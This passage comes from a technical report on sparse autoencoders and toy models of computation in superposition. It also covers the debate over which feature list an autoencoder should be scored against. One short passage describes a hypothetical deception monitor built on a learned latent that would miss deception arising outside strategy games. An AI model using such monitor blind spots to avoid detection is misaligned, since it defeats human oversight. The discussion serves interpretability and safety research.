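| SpaDE | In a region around a learned point | Those that are far apart in distance |

SpaDE, which the paper introduces, measures the squared distance from h to each latent's learned point, multiplies these distances by −λ, and projects the resulting list onto the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Many of these numbers can be zero, and the number of zeros depends on the input.

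Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat boundaries on clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept and placed at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could isolate the outer clusters but not the inner ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. A latent that responded to all of the right cluster and to two others of the same size would score 0.5.

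*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, claims that a latent never activates for a concept that violates the assumptions of its SAE type. The failure in the experiment is milder, since latents do activate for the inner cluster but also activate for other clusters.

TopK had some trouble with both clusters. If the encoder has no biases, doubling h doubles every latent's score, so the top k latents stay the same. The active latents therefore depend only on the direction of h, and two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin activate the same latents.

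TopK's other assumption is that every concept needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained at least 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions. The other types of sparse autoencoder used more latents for clusters that varied in more directions.

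The researchers also trained SAEs on a two-layer transformer that had learned an artificial grammar. Some SpaDE latents identified parts of speech with a perfect F1 score, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The researchers do not claim that SpaDE is best for every purpose, and they note that it can split one concept into overly specific latents. The parts of speech are labels from the grammar that generated the data, so a perfect F1 score doesn't establish that the transformer uses each one as a unit. The experiments with clusters did not involve a trained network.

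SpaDE's latents can return a belief state exactly if three of its points are at the corners of the triangle described earlier and λ is ⅓. The list before projection is then the three probabilities plus a constant, which the projection removes. Nobody seems to have tried this. With more than three latents, training might not keep this solution, because SpaDE's loss penalizes each active latent for its squared distance from h. For an even mixture of two states, the penalty is 0.75 using the corners and zero using a point placed on the mixture.

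A different type of SAE can help only if the network represents the variable and the latents have the wrong shape to capture it. SpaDE could isolate the middle sequence in the onion example, which no flat boundary can do. But with 30 symbols, there are 900 three-token sequences with A in second place, and their hidden vectors are interleaved with those of other sequences, so a single latent would not capture the variable. If the tokens leave a hidden state uncertain, no encoder can extract it. On the curve that the network does not use, a more flexible SAE might divide the data into even cleaner segments, but its latents would be no closer to the two numbers that the network uses.

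## A toy model that computes more functions than it has neurons

So far, this report has mainly covered how each network's hidden layer stores variables, but hidden layers also compute new variables from old ones. A layer may be able to compute more functions than it has neurons if the functions share neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. An SAE trained on such a layer could be scored against the functions' inputs, their outputs, or the patterns of neurons that connect the two.

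### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a toy model of this kind in 2025 to test methods that split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. It has 100 inputs. Each is nonzero with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E gives each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. Fifty ReLU neurons take their input from this space and write their results back to it. A residual connection adds the original input to these results, and W_Eᵀ converts the sum into 100 outputs.

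The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection supplies xᵢ, so it seems the neurons only have to compute the ReLU of each of the 100 inputs.

If the functions shared no neurons, the network could compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the other 50. ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 for an active input, so after dividing by p, this naive solution has a loss per feature of 1/12, or 0.083, while the trained network reached about 0.06. The trained network also treated all the inputs alike, so it appeared to compute all 100 functions.

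### An unintended second task

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons had a second task. The residual connection does not deliver x to the outputs. It delivers W_EᵀW_E x, and because the random directions are not quite perpendicular, every output receives a little of every other input. To reach the target, the neurons therefore have to produce

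ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The diagonal of this mixing matrix M is zero, and its other entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

The extra task of fitting M lowered the loss, although an extra task would normally raise it. Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and wrote M directly into the targets so that they could vary it. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network never beat the naive solution. When M had random entries with standard deviation σ, the loss fell as σ rose to about 0.03, then increased again. They also trained a network with M and then continued training it without M. The loss immediately returned to the naive level, so M did more than help training find a good way to compute the 100 functions.

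The weights also gave evidence of M's role. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The neurons read from and wrote to directions mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues.

A rough calculation suggests why this lowers the loss. Suppose the neurons respond linearly to positive inputs and ignore negative ones. For positive inputs, the target is then (I + M)x, and 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 directions of it. If M is zero, all 100 directions matter equally, and dropping half of them costs half the error. If M is a symmetric random matrix, the directions matter unequally, and the network can drop the 50 that matter least. With R = 20σ for the largest eigenvalue of M, the loss is about

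(1/6)(1/2 − 4R/3π + 3R²/8)

The last term includes the part of Mx that the network misses when inputs are negative. At σ = 0.032, the value for the original embedding, the predicted loss is 0.064, close to the trained network's. The predicted loss is lowest at σ = 0.028, which agrees with the experiments. The calculation also predicts that an input raises its own output by 63% of the correct amount on average, and Bhagat and colleagues measured around 70%. The calculation is approximate because it ignores that neurons that never respond to negative inputs can't have negative input weights. The researchers also built weights by hand, deriving them from M under a similar restriction. These weights beat the naive solution but not the trained network, and the researchers do not claim to fully understand the mechanism.

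The list of 100 functions was therefore a poor description of what the network had learned. The network was closer to a linear filter for 50 mixtures of the inputs. An SAE might not have exposed the mistake. When a single positive input is active, the hidden vector points along that input's column of weights, so an SAE could learn 100 latents that match the 100 columns. A researcher could think this confirmed the list, although it shows only that different inputs produce distinguishable hidden vectors.

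### Training on the fourth power of the error

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing matrix and changed the loss. It trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons without biases to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with p = 2%. The network learned only half the functions under the usual squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well under the $L^4$ loss, which is the mean fourth power of the error.

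The standard deviation of the features' squared errors, divided by the mean, measures how unevenly a network treats the features. This ratio was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and 0.031 for the L4 network. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave ratios below 0.05, so the low ratio is not specific to the fourth power.

This network's L4 loss is still about 28 times lower than the naive solution's, even though the targets no longer contain a mixing term for it to use. That is stronger evidence of computation in superposition than the network's even treatment of its inputs. Even treatment is not enough on its own, because the network of Braun and colleagues also treated its inputs alike.

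However, the L4 network has a higher squared error than the naive solution. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained both kinds of network with p = 1% and measured a mean squared error of 0.00119 for L4 and 0.00083 for ordinary training. Dividing by p gives 0.119 for L4 and 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.083 is the naive loss.

A rough estimate from these numbers helps explain why the exponent matters. When a feature is active alone with the value 1, the L4 network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returns 0.81 for it, which is 0.19 too low. If the networks trained by Borobia and colleagues behave similarly, the rest of their error corresponds to false outputs of about 0.08 on each of the other 99 features. The naive solution makes no error for half the features and an error of 1 for the other half.

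| Average cost of one active feature of value 1 | Naive solution | L4 network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.50 | about 0.006 |

The false outputs vary in size, so the real advantage under the fourth power is smaller than this table implies. But many small errors still give a higher loss than a few large ones under squared error, and a far lower loss under the fourth power. Whether the network computes 100 functions therefore depends partly on how much small interference a function can have and still count as computed.

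### A codeword for each feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the L4 network operates. The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input has large weights to only five to seven neurons, a set they call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so no neuron represents just one feature.

If only feature i is active and its value is positive, the neurons in its codeword become active and the ReLU silences the others. If the value is negative, the codeword neurons are silent and the others receive only a faint signal. The output weights that decode the codeword are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 after training. (A pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, such as one that maps 100 inputs to 50 neurons.)

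The researchers tested this account in three ways:

- They moved the activations that feature i produces onto the codeword neurons of feature j. The largest output was j for every pair of features with codewords of equal length.
- They replaced all the large input weights with one number and all the small ones with another, and used a scaled pseudoinverse as the readout. This network has three adjustable numbers, apart from the list of codewords, and its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.
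- They designed new codewords of five neurons each, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network.

The choice of codewords therefore doesn't matter much, as long as they are short and overlap little. The remaining gap comes from differences among the individual weights and from the readout. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights. This explains about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights, but the researchers could not explain the rest.

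The paper does not train an SAE on this network, but one with 100 latents could plausibly recover all the codewords. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, and two that share one neuron have a cosine similarity of only about 0.18. Of the inputs with at least one positive feature, 58% have exactly one. For these inputs, the hidden vector lies roughly along one codeword, and the L1 penalty favours a latent in that direction.

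Even a perfect latent would look mediocre if a researcher compared its activation with the input xᵢ. The hidden layer discards negative values almost completely, so the latent can follow only ReLU(xᵢ). At p = 2%, the correlation between xᵢ and ReLU(xᵢ) is 0.71. The same latent would have a correlation of 1 with the network's target output.

### Measuring the two solutions

Borobia and colleagues measured how the two losses arrange features in the hidden layer. The network they trained on squared error has no residual connection, so the results concern the naive solution and do not test the explanation based on the mixing matrix.

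One of their measures is leverage, the share of a feature's value that returns at its own output when we remove the ReLU and read the features with the pseudoinverse of the input weights. With 50 neurons, the leverages of the 100 features add up to 50, so the average is one half. In the L4 networks, every feature's leverage was between 0.48 and 0.52. In the networks trained on squared error, leverage ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, as we would expect if some features have a neuron to themselves and others are barely represented.

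They also tested the networks on inputs whose features were either 0 or 1. The ReLU changed only 4.6% of the values it received in the networks trained on squared error, compared with 48.6% in the L4 networks. With a threshold applied to the outputs, the squared-error networks agreed with a purely linear readout on 99.1% of inputs, and the L4 networks on 21.8%. Part of this difference comes from the choice of inputs, because a neuron that serves a single feature never receives a negative value when all the inputs are 0 or 1. Even so, the L4 networks rely on their nonlinearity for inputs on which the naive solution does not.

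A further measure shows how easily one can mistake a generic arrangement for a learned one. A linear readout of F features from d dimensions always has some cross-talk. If it returns each feature's own value correctly, the mean squared cross-talk is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

which is 0.0101 for 100 features and 50 neurons. The L4 networks came within 0.1% of this minimum, but random weights came within 2%. Nearness to the minimum is therefore not evidence that training found a good arrangement. A layer can even reach the minimum exactly while giving two features the same direction.

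Training does help in a stricter test, which measures how many features can be active before a linear rule with a threshold fails, in at least one case, to detect the hardest feature. The limit was four active features for the L4 networks and three for random weights. In the networks trained on squared error, the rule failed with only one active feature. When Borobia and colleagues froze random input weights and trained only the readout, the limit did not improve, so the benefit came from the learned codewords.

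### Every neuron helps with every pair

Functions can also share neurons without codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on 100 inputs, each either 0 or 1, with exactly three active at a time. The network had to report whether both inputs were active for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. It had 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout.

Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, with about three-quarters at the higher value. The values seemed to be assigned to inputs at random. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups by their pair of weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are as follows.

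| Active inputs | Both weights high (A) | Only the first high (B₁) | Only the second high (B₂) | Both weights low (C) | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons in each group. Every neuron contributed to every output, even when the network had as many neurons as input pairs and could have given each pair its own neuron.

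Earlier theoretical constructions used neurons that each took only a few inputs, much like the codewords of the L4 network. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit has less noise when few inputs are active, although his argument relies on approximations he did not prove. With ten or more active inputs, training began to tend toward solutions that did not compute AND properly.

The dense circuit makes it harder to say what the hidden layer represents. A different linear combination of the four groups gives XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is active, and other combinations give the remaining functions of the pair. Newgas found a similar readout when he froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the second. Decoding the AND of two inputs from the hidden layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there. In this network, the evidence that AND matters is that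 the trained readout computes it.

Newgas did not train an SAE either, and theory doesn't clearly predict what one would learn. Three active inputs can be chosen in 161,700 ways, and the L1 penalty for each hidden vector would be lowest if the SAE had a separate latent for each combination. An SAE with fewer latents might learn single inputs, pairs or less regular features, and only the pairs would match what the readout uses.

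### Ten neurons that approximate x²

In the L4 network, a single positive feature always moves the hidden vector along one line, because the neurons have no biases and doubling the input therefore doubles every activation. Most functions cannot be computed this way. The critics of activation-only methods who gave the curve examples illustrate the problem with ten neurons that approximate x².

We can build such a network by hand for x between 0 and 1. Let neuron k, for k = 0 to 9, compute

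hₖ = ReLU(x − k/10)

and let the output be

0.1h₀ + 0.2(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₉)

As x increases past each multiple of 0.1, another neuron becomes active and makes the output steeper. The output equals x² at these points and is within 0.0025 of it between them.

The hidden space has ten dimensions, but the readout uses only one direction in it, the weight vector w = (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.2). Moving h in any direction perpendicular to w leaves the output unchanged. If "represented" means stored and read, the represented variable is x², and its direction is w.

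Training an SAE on h does not favour a latent along w. As x goes from 0 to 1, the hidden vector traces a bent path through the ten-dimensional space, and the L1 penalty favours latents that point along vectors on that path. The cosine similarity of these vectors with w ranges from 0.16, when only the first neuron is active, to 0.84 at x = 1, so none would pass a threshold of 0.90. The SAE would more likely learn several latents, each covering a different range of x.

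More data or better training would not solve this because different readouts can use the same hidden vectors, as with the pairs of features. With the output weights 0.01, 0.06, 0.12 and so on up to 0.54, the same ten neurons approximate x³. The hidden vectors also contain the generating variable x, since h₀ equals x, but neither network outputs x by itself.

### Many circuits in one layer

An obvious objection to this example is that the readout is a single row of weights, so anyone who looks at it sees the direction immediately. The critics accept this and describe a larger layer in which the answer is harder to see. It has 40,000 neurons and computes 80,000 functions of sparse inputs. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. The layer writes its results into a 10,000-dimensional space.

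The output weights still help narrow the search. They can carry forward at most 10,000 of the hidden layer's 40,000 dimensions, so at least 30,000 have no effect on anything later. But the network has packed 80,000 results into the remaining 10,000 dimensions, and a researcher has to find their individual directions.

An SAE trained on the activations has to reconstruct all 40,000 dimensions, including those that are never used. The critics expect its latents to cluster around the ten-dimensional spaces of the individual functions. Many would look meaningful, for example because they are active only when a certain input is between 0.6 and 0.7. Their interactions with the next layer would also seem very complicated, since each latent would contribute a different amount to the real output.

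This layer is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that trained language models contain circuits of exactly this kind. The trained toy networks partly support it, because functions share neurons in both the L4 network and the AND network. But the L4 network gives each function a single direction, which makes it an easier case for an SAE than the circuit for x².

### Inputs, codewords or outputs

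In the x² example, the direction in which a variable changes h differs from the direction along which the readout measures it, though the two coincide in the original toy model. An SAE's decoder has to rebuild h, so we can expect its columns to match only the directions in which variables change h. In the L4 network, each output reads roughly the same neurons that its input activates, so the two directions nearly agree. We can then fairly compare decoder directions with the codewords, and latent activations with the outputs ReLU(xᵢ).

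x² has no single codeword, so a better test is whether one latent's activation follows x², or whether a few latents together produce the same change in output as the circuit. The AND network needs a similar comparison with the 4,950 pairs. For Braun and colleagues' network, the comparison has to use the network's actual outputs, because the intended list of 100 functions was wrong.

The inputs are the least suitable target for all of these hidden layers, even though they are the generating features. Each layer is meant to transform the inputs, and even untrained weights often preserve them well enough for an SAE to find. A high score against the inputs would therefore be weak evidence of what the network had learned to compute. The outputs are a better target, although, as with x², the hidden vectors may not contain enough information for an SAE to find the directions that the readout uses.

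## Which list an autoencoder should be judged against, and how to test it

For hidden layers that compute something new, the outputs were a fairer target than the generating features. Researchers disagree about how far that reasoning extends. Some would still score an SAE against the generating features, some would score it against whatever the network uses, and others doubt that it has to match any particular list.

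### The features that generated the data

The researcher chooses the generating features before training anything, so nobody can adjust the target to suit the result. The same list applies to every network trained on the data, which makes scores comparable. The generating features also stand in for the facts about the world that people hope to find in a language model, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

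A list from outside the network is also the only way to notice a concept that the network should have learned but didn't, because weights and activations show only what the network does. A reader made this point in a forum discussion of activation-only methods, and added that weights have no meaning without data. Two classifiers could have identical weights but separate different things, and we would have to know what those things were to say whether either classifier was safe.

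These are good reasons to keep the generating list, but they don't require us to grade the SAE against it. A researcher can instead report the share of the generating features that the toy model stores and the share of those stored features that the SAE recovers. This keeps the information about the toy model's omissions without counting them as SAE errors.

The generating list can also be ambiguous. The months, for example, could be 12 features or one position on a circle. A network may also store variables that aren't on the list. If it repeats a step several times, it might keep a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, and an SAE that found the counter would get no credit.

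### The features that the model uses

The critics of activation-only methods, who gave the curve and x² examples, distinguish two kinds of features. *Features of the activations* explain the statistical structure of the hidden vectors. One could define them as the decomposition that describes the hidden vectors at each layer in the fewest bits. *Features of the model* are the variables the network uses in its computation. The critics imagine a graph with a node for every feature and a line wherever the network uses one feature to compute another. The features of the model are those that make this graph as simple as possible, with few lines and separate groups of nodes for separate jobs.

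This definition can distinguish two networks with identical hidden vectors. In the toy model trained on pairs of features, the readout has four outputs, one per feature. If the nodes are the four original directions, each has a nonzero weight to its own output and the opposite feature's, for a total of 8 lines. Each diagonal direction has a nonzero weight to all four outputs, so the four diagonals need 16 lines. The second network's readout outputs pairs instead, so the diagonals need 8 lines and the original directions need 16.

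Counting is harder in the pentagon. Every pair of columns has a nonzero dot product, so the graph has 25 lines if we count all nonzero weights. When a single feature is active, the bias and the ReLU remove the interference, and only 5 of the lines have any effect. The definition therefore needs a rule for ignoring weak connections.

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim proposes a more practical criterion, that features should be recognisable from the weights without the full dataset. In his test, someone receives five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to say which are which. They can run the network on an individual prompt but can't look at the dataset.

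The columns of the pentagon would pass. With unit columns and a bias of −0.309, moving h away from zero along a column makes one output positive once h reaches a length of 0.309, and that output is 0.691 at length 1. Halfway between two neighbouring columns, every output stays at zero until h reaches a length of 0.382, and then two outputs rise together, to 0.5 each at length 1. Someone who had only W and the bias could therefore pick out the five real directions.

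Heimersheim doesn't think this success tells us much about language models. The toy model's only task is to compress its features and return them, so it is natural for an SAE, which also compresses, to arrive at the same ones. He gives two hypothetical examples of how a language model might differ:

- Someone trains a language model on text without Wikipedia, then trains an SAE on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its objective style. The model never encountered these during training and so, Heimersheim argues, never reserved a direction for them.
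- Someone trains an SAE on a language model that is playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and finds a latent for strategic deception. The model actually uses a feature for power dynamics, and the cases of deception in these games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception that the same power-dynamics feature produced elsewhere.

He objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the data. Training the SAE on the same data as the model would not remove these latents, because a model doesn't necessarily use every concept that is common in its training data. He doesn't object when an SAE misses a feature because the SAE's training data lack the concept, since the model still has that feature.

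The Wikipedia example is less clear-cut than it looks, because a model could have learned about citations from journals and about neutral prose from textbooks. The "Wikipedia" latent would then be a combination of features that the model does use. The objection that weights have no meaning without data is only partly right. Someone can recognise from W that the pentagon has five special directions without knowing that one of them stands for a floppy ear, so data is needed to name the directions but may not be needed to find them.

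### Any faithful description that people can read

In the dispute over composed pairs, one reader argued that a network has no concept of either "red" or "red square", only its own internal language, which the researcher has to translate. On this view, one latent for "red square" and separate latents for "red" and "square" are both usable translations, as long as each describes the activations faithfully. The reader added that analysing a computation at more than one level of detail can be useful.

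One critic replied that the same defence would justify using individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, whereas an SAE always leaves some error, and every model feature is a linear combination of neurons. If researchers may use later layers to work out how an SAE's latents combine into the features the network uses, they may do the same with neurons. The critic considers working this out to be the whole purpose of a decomposition.

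The reader accepted the comparison but not the conclusion, because people can't easily tell from a list of neuron activations which concepts a network represents. Knowing those concepts would be a great achievement, even without knowing the structure in which the network uses them. The reader was also unsure that SAEs find these concepts.

This position therefore depends mainly on readability. Faithfulness alone would favour the neurons, so the latents must be readable enough to justify their reconstruction error. Readability may be enough for some purposes, such as searching a large set of documents for a topic. Heimersheim accepts this use of SAEs as tools for describing and manipulating activations, and asks for extra evidence only when someone claims that the latents are the model's own features. A deception monitor depends on that stronger claim because it has to keep working on data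 unlike the SAE's training data.

### Different lists for different circuits

All these positions assume that one list could describe a layer. Bushnaq's *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis* questions that assumption. It separates three claims that people often treat as one: that each feature is a single number, that a linear readout can recover that number from h, and that h is the sum of the features' directions scaled by their values. The first two can be true even when the third is false.

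In his example, a language model has 1,000 features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot". It stores them in a 50-dimensional space spanned by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read an attribute, for instance to conclude that a furry animal may bother someone with an allergy. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, and a linear readout can recover each of them.

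But h is not the sum of all 1,050. If only an elephant is present, the elephant feature alone equals h, and the elephant's 50 attribute values also add up to h, so the total is 2h. Halving every activation fixes the total, but then no activation equals the number that a circuit reads. A circuit that reads "elephant" would get half its input from the elephant latent and half from 50 attribute latents.

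If the attribute directions are perpendicular and the animal directions are random, the L1 penalty is lower for the list of animals. Representing one animal of length 1 with a single latent gives a penalty of 1. Representing it as a mixture of attributes takes 50 coefficients with a root-mean-square size of 1/√50, and their absolute values add up to about 5.6. An SAE with enough latents would therefore tend to learn the animals, and a circuit that uses only size would appear to depend on all 1,000 of them. An SAE with too few latents for the animals would have to use something closer to the attributes.

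We can build a much smaller case from the toy model trained on pairs by giving its hidden layer two readouts, one for the four separate features and one for the four pairs, so that it represents both sets. An SAE with eight latents could match all eight directions perfectly. But when x₁ and y₁ are active with equal values, their two latents together reconstruct h, and so does the pair's latent alone, so the eight activations can't all be right on the same input. A cosine score wouldn't detect this because it compares only directions.

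Several readers objected that if an elephant is just a sum of attributes, the attributes are the real units and the model does not represent elephants separately. Bushnaq answered that one could equally call the neurons the real units. Describing the model by attributes would turn each stored fact about elephants into a circuit with 50 connections, which obscures the simple lookup that the model performs.

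Another reader imagined fine-tuning the model on how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. Older circuits would keep reading the old mixture of attributes while newer ones read a slightly different mixture, so an interpretability tool that labeled both mixtures "elephant" would be wrong. Bushnaq agreed that such a tool would be bad, but said fine-tuning could also shift the elephant direction in an ordinary model.

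The example is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq says he is guessing that such cases are common. If he is right, a single recovery score for a layer makes little sense, and researchers would have to score the latents separately against what each circuit reads. The problem doesn't arise in the toy superposition model because one readout uses all of h.

### Readable latents from untrained networks

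If readability is the standard, we need to know how easily an SAE can meet it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
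- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

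The SAEs were TopK with k = 32, had 64 times as many latents as dimensions, and were trained on 100 million tokens. To measure readability, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of when each one activates. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. They scored its accuracy on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect judgement gets 1.

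For the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with those of the trained version, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated a latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models, latents at every layer mostly responded to one or a few. A latent that activates only on the word "the" gets a high readability score because it is easy to explain, but the explanation describes the input text and not what the network learned.

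Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one explanation pipeline. They claim only that average readability scores can't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained transformers. They cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones, and suggest that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way words are.

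Heap and colleagues' explanation for the random models also matters for toy experiments. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of sparse features, Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the values. Multiplying it by a random matrix R gives RDz, a sum of the same sparse features along new directions, so the layer preserves the features without learning anything. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with a ReLU can make its input look sparser, even if that input is random noise. They did not determine which effect dominates in the transformers.

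Before training, the toy superposition model's columns are random and almost certainly all nonzero, so h contains every generating feature. Training may then shrink some columns to zero. With enough hidden dimensions for an SAE to separate the features, the SAE could therefore score higher against the generating list on the untrained model than on the trained one. Scoring an SAE on the untrained model would be a simple control to show how much of the score the model's training can explain.

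### Comparing latents with the weights

In the toy superposition model, the columns of W show most directly which features the model represents, because the readout uses the same columns as the encoder. A researcher can remove features whose columns are near zero, group those whose columns coincide, and match latents to what remains. One-to-one matching stops a single latent from getting credit for several features. *SynthSAEBench* checks whether several latents match the same feature with a uniqueness score, which is the number of different features among the latents' best matches divided by the number of latents. Ten latents, two aligned with each of the pentagon's five columns, would have perfect cosines but a uniqueness of only 0.5.

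A latent should match its feature in activation as well as direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a score computed by pairing each latent with the feature it correlates with best, then measuring how often the two are active together. Using this score alongside cosine similarity would reveal latents that point in the right direction but never activate.

The comparison depends on how closely W is tied to the readout. If the network has separate weights for encoding and decoding, the encoder's columns show how a feature enters h but not whether it is used afterward. If there are nonlinear layers before h, as in the recurrent networks and transformers, no single matrix shows how features are represented in h, so the researcher has to change h and observe the effect.

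### Removing and steering latents

To remove a latent, the researcher subtracts its contribution fⱼdⱼ from h and runs the rest of the network. To steer with it, they add a multiple of dⱼ instead. If nothing changes on inputs where the latent is active, the latent probably describes structure that the network ignores. The inputs have to be realistic. In the Wikipedia model, for example, the word "Beatles" had almost no effect on its own but did have an effect in passages about the band.

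An effect on the output is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a latent in the pentagon points 20 degrees from feature 1's column towards feature 2's. With unit columns and a bias of −0.309, setting h to a unit vector in each direction gives these outputs.

| Direction of the latent | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly along column 1 | 0.691 | 0 |
| 20 degrees towards column 2 | 0.631 | 0.307 |

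The intended effect falls by only 9%, so a researcher who looked only at output 1 would accept the wrong direction. The side effect on output 2 shows the error, because we know that in the toy model a latent for feature 1 should not change output 2. In a language model, as one reader noted, nobody knows exactly how the model should behave when steered with a correct feature.

A latent can also pass the test without being a unit that the network uses. In the circle example, later layers process the two coordinates separately, but each SAE latent covers an arc. Removing an active latent changes both coordinates and therefore the output, even though the network doesn't use arcs as units. Removing any latent that carries information the network uses will change the output in a similar way.

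*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a practical reason for caution. It compares ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three baselines. One fixes the decoder directions at random starting values, another does the same with the encoder weights, and the third lets the decoder directions move only if they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. On readability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

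The third version is less random than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at that point and the SAE has 73,728 latents, so the nearest starting direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given target. Moving that latent as far as the constraint allows can raise this to about 0.67, so the SAE can still learn a lot. Still, if a constrained SAE edits behaviour as well as an unconstrained one, success at editing doesn't show that each latent has found its own feature.

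Bal also removed and steered latents in a small toy model. The cosine between a latent and its feature correlated at 0.66 with how specifically the latent controlled that feature's output. This is an informal result from one network, and it partly repeats the finding that some well-matched latents never activate, since removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing.

### Training the SAE on the network's output

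A researcher can include the readout in training instead of testing the latents afterwards. An end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction ĥ through the rest of the frozen network, and its loss compares the resulting output with the original output. The SAE therefore doesn't have to reconstruct parts of h that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The ten neurons that approximate x² show the benefit. The readout multiplies h by the weights w = (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.2), which have a length of 0.608. Suppose one latent with a unit direction d has to produce the correct output. Its activation f must satisfy

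f (w·d) = w·h

The product w·d is largest when d points along w, so that direction needs the smallest activation and therefore the lowest L1 penalty. This makes w the best direction for an end-to-end SAE to learn, although an ordinary SAE's objective doesn't favor it. At x = 1, the activation along w is 1.64, whereas an exact reconstruction of h has a penalty of at least 1.96. At that input, the end-to-end SAE leaves 30% of the squared length of h unexplained without making the output worse.

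This helps only if the network ignores some directions in h. In the toy model trained on pairs, the readout uses both dimensions. The original directions and the diagonals both rebuild h exactly, so both leave the output unchanged. The L1 penalty therefore still selects the diagonals when all inputs are pairs. The arcs of a circle remain for the same reason if later layers use both coordinates.

Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through sparse latents, have a similar weakness. A reader gave the example of a layer that rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could split the curve into segments before the rotation and predict the same segments after it. The critics agreed that standard transcoders don't solve the problem, but they think that using information from several layers is a step in the right direction.

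Matching the output can also favour solutions that do well under only one way of measuring the match. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that transcoders trained end to end on a small language model overfitted their training objective and did worse when the evaluation changed.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, where Heimersheim's criterion says features should be visible. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

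W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is called a subcomponent. It measures the input along v and writes the result along u. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training then imposes three requirements:

1. The subcomponents must add up to W.
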